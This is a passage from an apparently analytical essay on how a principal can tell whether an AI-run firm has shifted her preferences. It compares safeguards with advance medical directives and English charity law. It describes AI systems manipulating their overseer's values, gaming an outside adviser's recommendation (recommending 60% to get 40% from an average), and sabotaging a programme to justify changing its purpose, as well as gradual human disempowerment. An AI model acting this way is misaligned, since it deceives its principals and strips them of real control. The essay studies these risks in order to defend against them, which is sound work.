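Both histories could produce the same 40 numbers, so no limit on the size of the change can permit one and forbid the other, as with Maya's two chatbots. The limit of 0.2 stops both changes when the weight reaches 0.7. In the second history, the firm then has to keep producing tests that fewer and fewer people need, which is reward lock-in applied to a whole firm. A looser limit lets both changes go further.

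The total is more useful as a trigger for a check than as a limit. Each time the weight has moved another 0.1 from its original value, the firm could freeze it until Ruth justifies the change with outside evidence. With steps of 0.02, this would happen at most once every five reviews, or eight times in ten years. The report for each check should give the weight's full distance from its original value. If it measured only from the last approved value, Ruth could approve eight changes of 0.1 without seeing a figure larger than 0.1.

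### Boards, electorates and successors

If a board of nine directors runs the firm instead of Ruth, its majority can change because members leave. An organisation that helps draw up the shortlist for vacancies could change the board's preferences without changing any director's mind, much as Krueger and colleagues' news recommender could affect which readers stayed. A record of the board's average view would not show whether directors had changed their minds or been replaced. The board would need a record of each director's aims from before their first briefing.

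The board could also give four directors the organisation's report and five a report by someone independent. With so few people, the board would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the organisation's report moved directors by about 1.9 standard deviations, five times the effect of the openly persuasive conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment. This is still worthwhile because a majority of the directors would see a report the organisation hadn't written, and any disagreement would give them a reason to look further.

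An electorate has millions of members, so researchers can at least run large experiments. But voters influence one another, and researchers can't set up a control group for a whole country. Some voters also die and others reach voting age, so an electorate's average preference can change in ten years even if no individual's does.

Comparing people's preferences with a baseline may not show whether they still direct the organisation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that elections could continue while mattering less. Politicians might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the current law is. Governments would also have less reason to listen to citizens if AI generated most of the tax revenue and staffed the security services. Voters' preferences could then match every baseline and still have little effect on what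 the state does.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that we lack external reference points for measuring how well many large social systems serve people. They suggest tracking control directly, for example through the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Ruth could similarly count how often she chooses an option that the firm's systems didn't propose. A count of zero over three years would be worrying whether or not her preferences had changed.

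Their account is a forecast based on incentives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters for the most extreme outcomes, but less for the narrower worry about politicians and advice, which requires only that AI systems are good enough for politicians to rely on.

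Successors raise a different problem. Suppose Ruth retires and is replaced by Omar, who would give malaria tests a weight of 0.3. Nobody's preferences have changed, because Omar is a different person. If the initial-preference baseline uses his preferences on his first day, the founding aim can disappear immediately. If he has worked at the firm for years, or its systems helped to select him, those preferences aren't independent of the firm. But if the baseline uses Ruth's preferences, it binds Omar to views he never held.

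### What could replace an estimate?

Nobody can estimate what Ruth would have wanted without the firm, so she needs evidence that the firm doesn't control. She has four main ways to get it.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A dated record of aims, with reasons | Slow drift, and reasons that no longer hold | Questions nobody foresaw, and mistakes in the original aims |
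| Advice from outside the organisation | Options and facts that the reports left out | Blind spots the adviser shares with the organisation, and the adviser's own influence |
| Comparison with people the organisation hasn't briefed | Views that people hold only after its briefings | Influence that has reached everyone |
| Amendment after a delay | Enthusiasm that fades | Influence that lasts or that the organisation keeps renewing |

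The reasons are the most important part of the record. If Ruth writes "sell malaria tests at cost, because nobody else supplies them", a later reader can check whether the reason still holds. Without the reason, the reader can only obey the instruction or drop it. Someone outside the firm should keep the record, so that the firm can't reword it.

Ruth should also record some decisions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to convey their attitude to risk to an AI agent, either through 13 choices between lotteries or through written instructions. About half conveyed it better through their choices, a quarter did better with instructions, and for the rest both worked equally well. Choosing between lotteries is much simpler than running a firm, but the result suggests that a written mandate alone would misrepresent many people. Before the firm's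 first report, Ruth could decide twenty or thirty invented cases and explain each decision.

A record can also stay the same while the firm's conduct changes. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) simulates AI farming agents that each follow a short written constitution, and likens one of their failure modes to a familiar problem in companies, whose constitutions may keep their public-spirited language while competition makes profit and growth the real criteria. Whoever checks the record therefore has to compare it with what the firm spends and sells.

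Outside advice works less well if the firm can anticipate it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser whose client may also consult a personal AI system, and finds that the adviser has an incentive to adjust its recommendation to counteract the AI's. Suppose the firm's systems favour a 40% cut to the malaria programme and expect an outsider to recommend 20%. If Ruth will take the average, they can get 40% by recommending 60%. She can make this harder by asking the outsider to propose options before either of them has seen the firm's report, and by not announcing when she will do so.

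She also has to choose her advisers carefully. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice from several AI advisers. When they then chose advisers for new tasks, they shifted towards those whose decisions matched their own values. If the firm has already changed Ruth's values, she may well choose an outsider who agrees with the new ones. She could avoid this by naming the adviser in year zero or letting someone else choose. Talking to peers helped the executives in Parra-Moyano and colleagues' experiment, but peers whose own firms run on the same model may share its priorities.

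People whom the firm hasn't briefed may disagree with Ruth just because they know less. To separate knowledge from influence, she could give a panel the evidence in stages. The panel would decide first from the founding record alone, again after reading facts gathered by an outsider, and finally after reading the firm's own report. If free government tests explain her change of mind, the panel should start to agree with her at the second stage. If it agrees only at the third, the cause is either the firm's framing or facts that only the firm has, and an auditor can check those facts. This is the only one of the four safeguards that directly addresses the difference between the two histories. It still can't prove what changed Ruth's mind, because she may have reached a defensible view for bad reasons.

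A delay can help because persuasion often fades, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But their participants had gone back to their ordinary lives, whereas Ruth would receive two more reports during a six-month delay, so the firm's systems would have to stop arguing for the change during that time. She would also need an exception for urgent actions, such as withdrawing a faulty test, and a time limit on anything the firm does under that exception.

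### Advance medical directives

Courts and philosophers have long dealt with earlier wishes that conflict with present ones. In an advance directive, people give instructions about their medical care in case they later can't decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* discusses a woman who takes pride in her intellect and asks doctors not to prolong her life if she develops dementia. Once she has it, she no longer cares about her intellect and enjoys gardening and music.

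The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would follow her directive. He separates experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which are interests in making what we value a reality. Critical interests don't depend on our experiencing the result, so it makes sense to preserve a wooden boat for the sake of a sailor who loved it, even after the sailor's death. Dworkin also holds that a patient who has lost the capacity for autonomy can't replace the critical interests she formed while she had it.

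The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future, so serving interests she no longer has is pointless. The patient may also have changed so drastically that she is no longer the person who signed the directive. In *Advance Care Planning*, Dresser also gives practical reasons to limit directives. People may lack the information to make an informed choice, they are poor at predicting what life with dementia will be like, and following the directive may harm the person they have become.

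Dworkin's argument gives Ruth's younger self little authority over her, because it applies only to people who have lost their autonomy. A heavily manipulated principal might count as having lost hers, since Dworkin defines autonomy as the ability to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self", and a preference that the firm has instilled may not be genuine. But applying the argument to her would require proof that the firm instilled the preference, and that proof is missing. It would also be dangerous to let others overrule a principal merely because she had changed her mind.

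The distinction between the two kinds of interest is more helpful. The record should include Ruth's wish that poor regions have malaria tests, which is a critical interest, but not her early liking for short reports. Dresser's doubts about prediction apply to Ruth at least as strongly as to patients, since nobody can foresee ten years in the life of an AI-run firm. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* goes further and argues that respecting people's autonomy means honouring only the desires they still have. On that view, Ruth's record can be evidence that something has gone wrong but cannot bind her.

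English law limits the force of earlier wishes. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an advance refusal of treatment applies only while the patient can't decide. It fails if the patient withdrew it while still able to, or did something clearly inconsistent with it. It also fails if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances the patient didn't foresee have arisen and would have changed the decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the examples of a Jehovah's Witness who refused blood transfusions but later converted to Islam, and of a new drug that makes treatment much easier to bear.

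The rule about unforeseen circumstances would work well for Ruth's firm. Free government tests are like the new drug, and if her record gives her reasons, a reviewer can tell that the tests matter. The rule about inconsistent conduct would be much riskier. Her 40 approvals all conflict with the founding aim, so the firm could use them to argue that she had abandoned that aim, even though its own systems had chosen the options. This risk is smaller in medicine, because doctors rarely control what a patient sees for ten years.

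A patient couldn't get around that rule either. Ruck Keene (2026), in *Advance Decisions*, explains that a directive can't oblige others to ignore later behaviour that seems to contradict it. In one case, a judge held that behaviour can count even after the patient has lost the capacity to decide. These rules protect people from being held to a form they once signed, and a principal needs the same protection. In Ruth's case, though, reviewers should give her behaviour less weight when the firm's own systems set up the choice.

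In older English cases, courts also considered whether someone had put undue pressure on the patient who made the directive. The Act doesn't expressly keep this test, but Ruck Keene strongly suspects that courts would find some way to disregard a vulnerable person's directive. In an AI-run firm, a reviewer should apply the test to Ruth's amendments rather than her founding aims, which she wrote before the firm could influence her.

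An expiry date can cancel a person's instructions when they are unable to renew them. This nearly happened to a man with motor neurone disease who could communicate only by moving his eyes. He had a directive to stop life-sustaining treatment once he could no longer communicate. The form, which came from the internet, had a box marked "valid until", and someone had filled in a date. By the time a dispute about the directive reached the court, that date was days away, and he appeared unable to make a new directive. The judge upheld the directive after finding that he had never agreed to the date. If Ruth's founding aims expired after ten years unless she renewed them, they could lapse while she was ill or while the firm delayed the review. A review date is safer if the aims stay in force until someone with the authority to change them does so.

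### Charitable trusts

Charity law is closer to Omar's situation, because the people whose wishes count are often dead. In England and Wales, a court or the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, can change the purposes of a gift under the doctrine of cy-près, roughly "as near as possible". The *Charities Act 2011* allows this if, for example, the trustees have fulfilled the original purposes as far as possible or can't carry them out. The same part of the Act, *Cy-près powers and assistance and supervision of charities by court and Commission*, also allows it if others have since adequately provided for the purposes, or if the purposes are no longer a suitable and effective use of the money. In deciding what is suitable, the court considers the spirit of the gift and current social and economic conditions.

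The National Fund is an extreme example, because it was meant to grow until it could pay off Britain's entire national debt. According to WTLR's *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd v HM Attorney General* (2024), a law report, the chance of that happening was "vanishingly small", and keeping to the purpose would have left the money unused indefinitely. The court could therefore change the purpose, but not to whatever seemed most useful. WTLR's *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd* (2022), which reports an earlier stage of the case, explains that the court had to assume that a new purpose close to the original was desirable, and also had to consider the need for one that would work in current conditions.

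These rules handle the two histories of Ruth's firm better than any limit on numbers. Free government tests would count as others providing for the purpose, and a test for a neglected disease would be close to the spirit of the original aim. A founder's fading interest would not be enough by itself to justify a change. Omar could propose one, but he too would have to point to something in the world that justified it. If Ruth wrote such grounds into the firm's constitution and gave the decision to an outside body, neither she nor Omar could amend the aim just because the reports had persuaded them. But she also couldn't amend it just because she had thought harder about what matters.

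The process also depends on insiders. The *Charities Act 2011* requires trustees to take steps towards a change when the case calls for one, so they have to notice the need and gather the evidence. In an AI-run organisation, most of that evidence would come from its own systems, which could also create the grounds for a change. If they ran the malaria programme badly for five years, it would no longer be an effective use of the money. The outside body would then have to establish why the programme had failed. This is also a causal question, but outsiders can investigate it by examining costs, deliveries and how other suppliers did in the same regions, without reconstructing what Ruth would have wanted.
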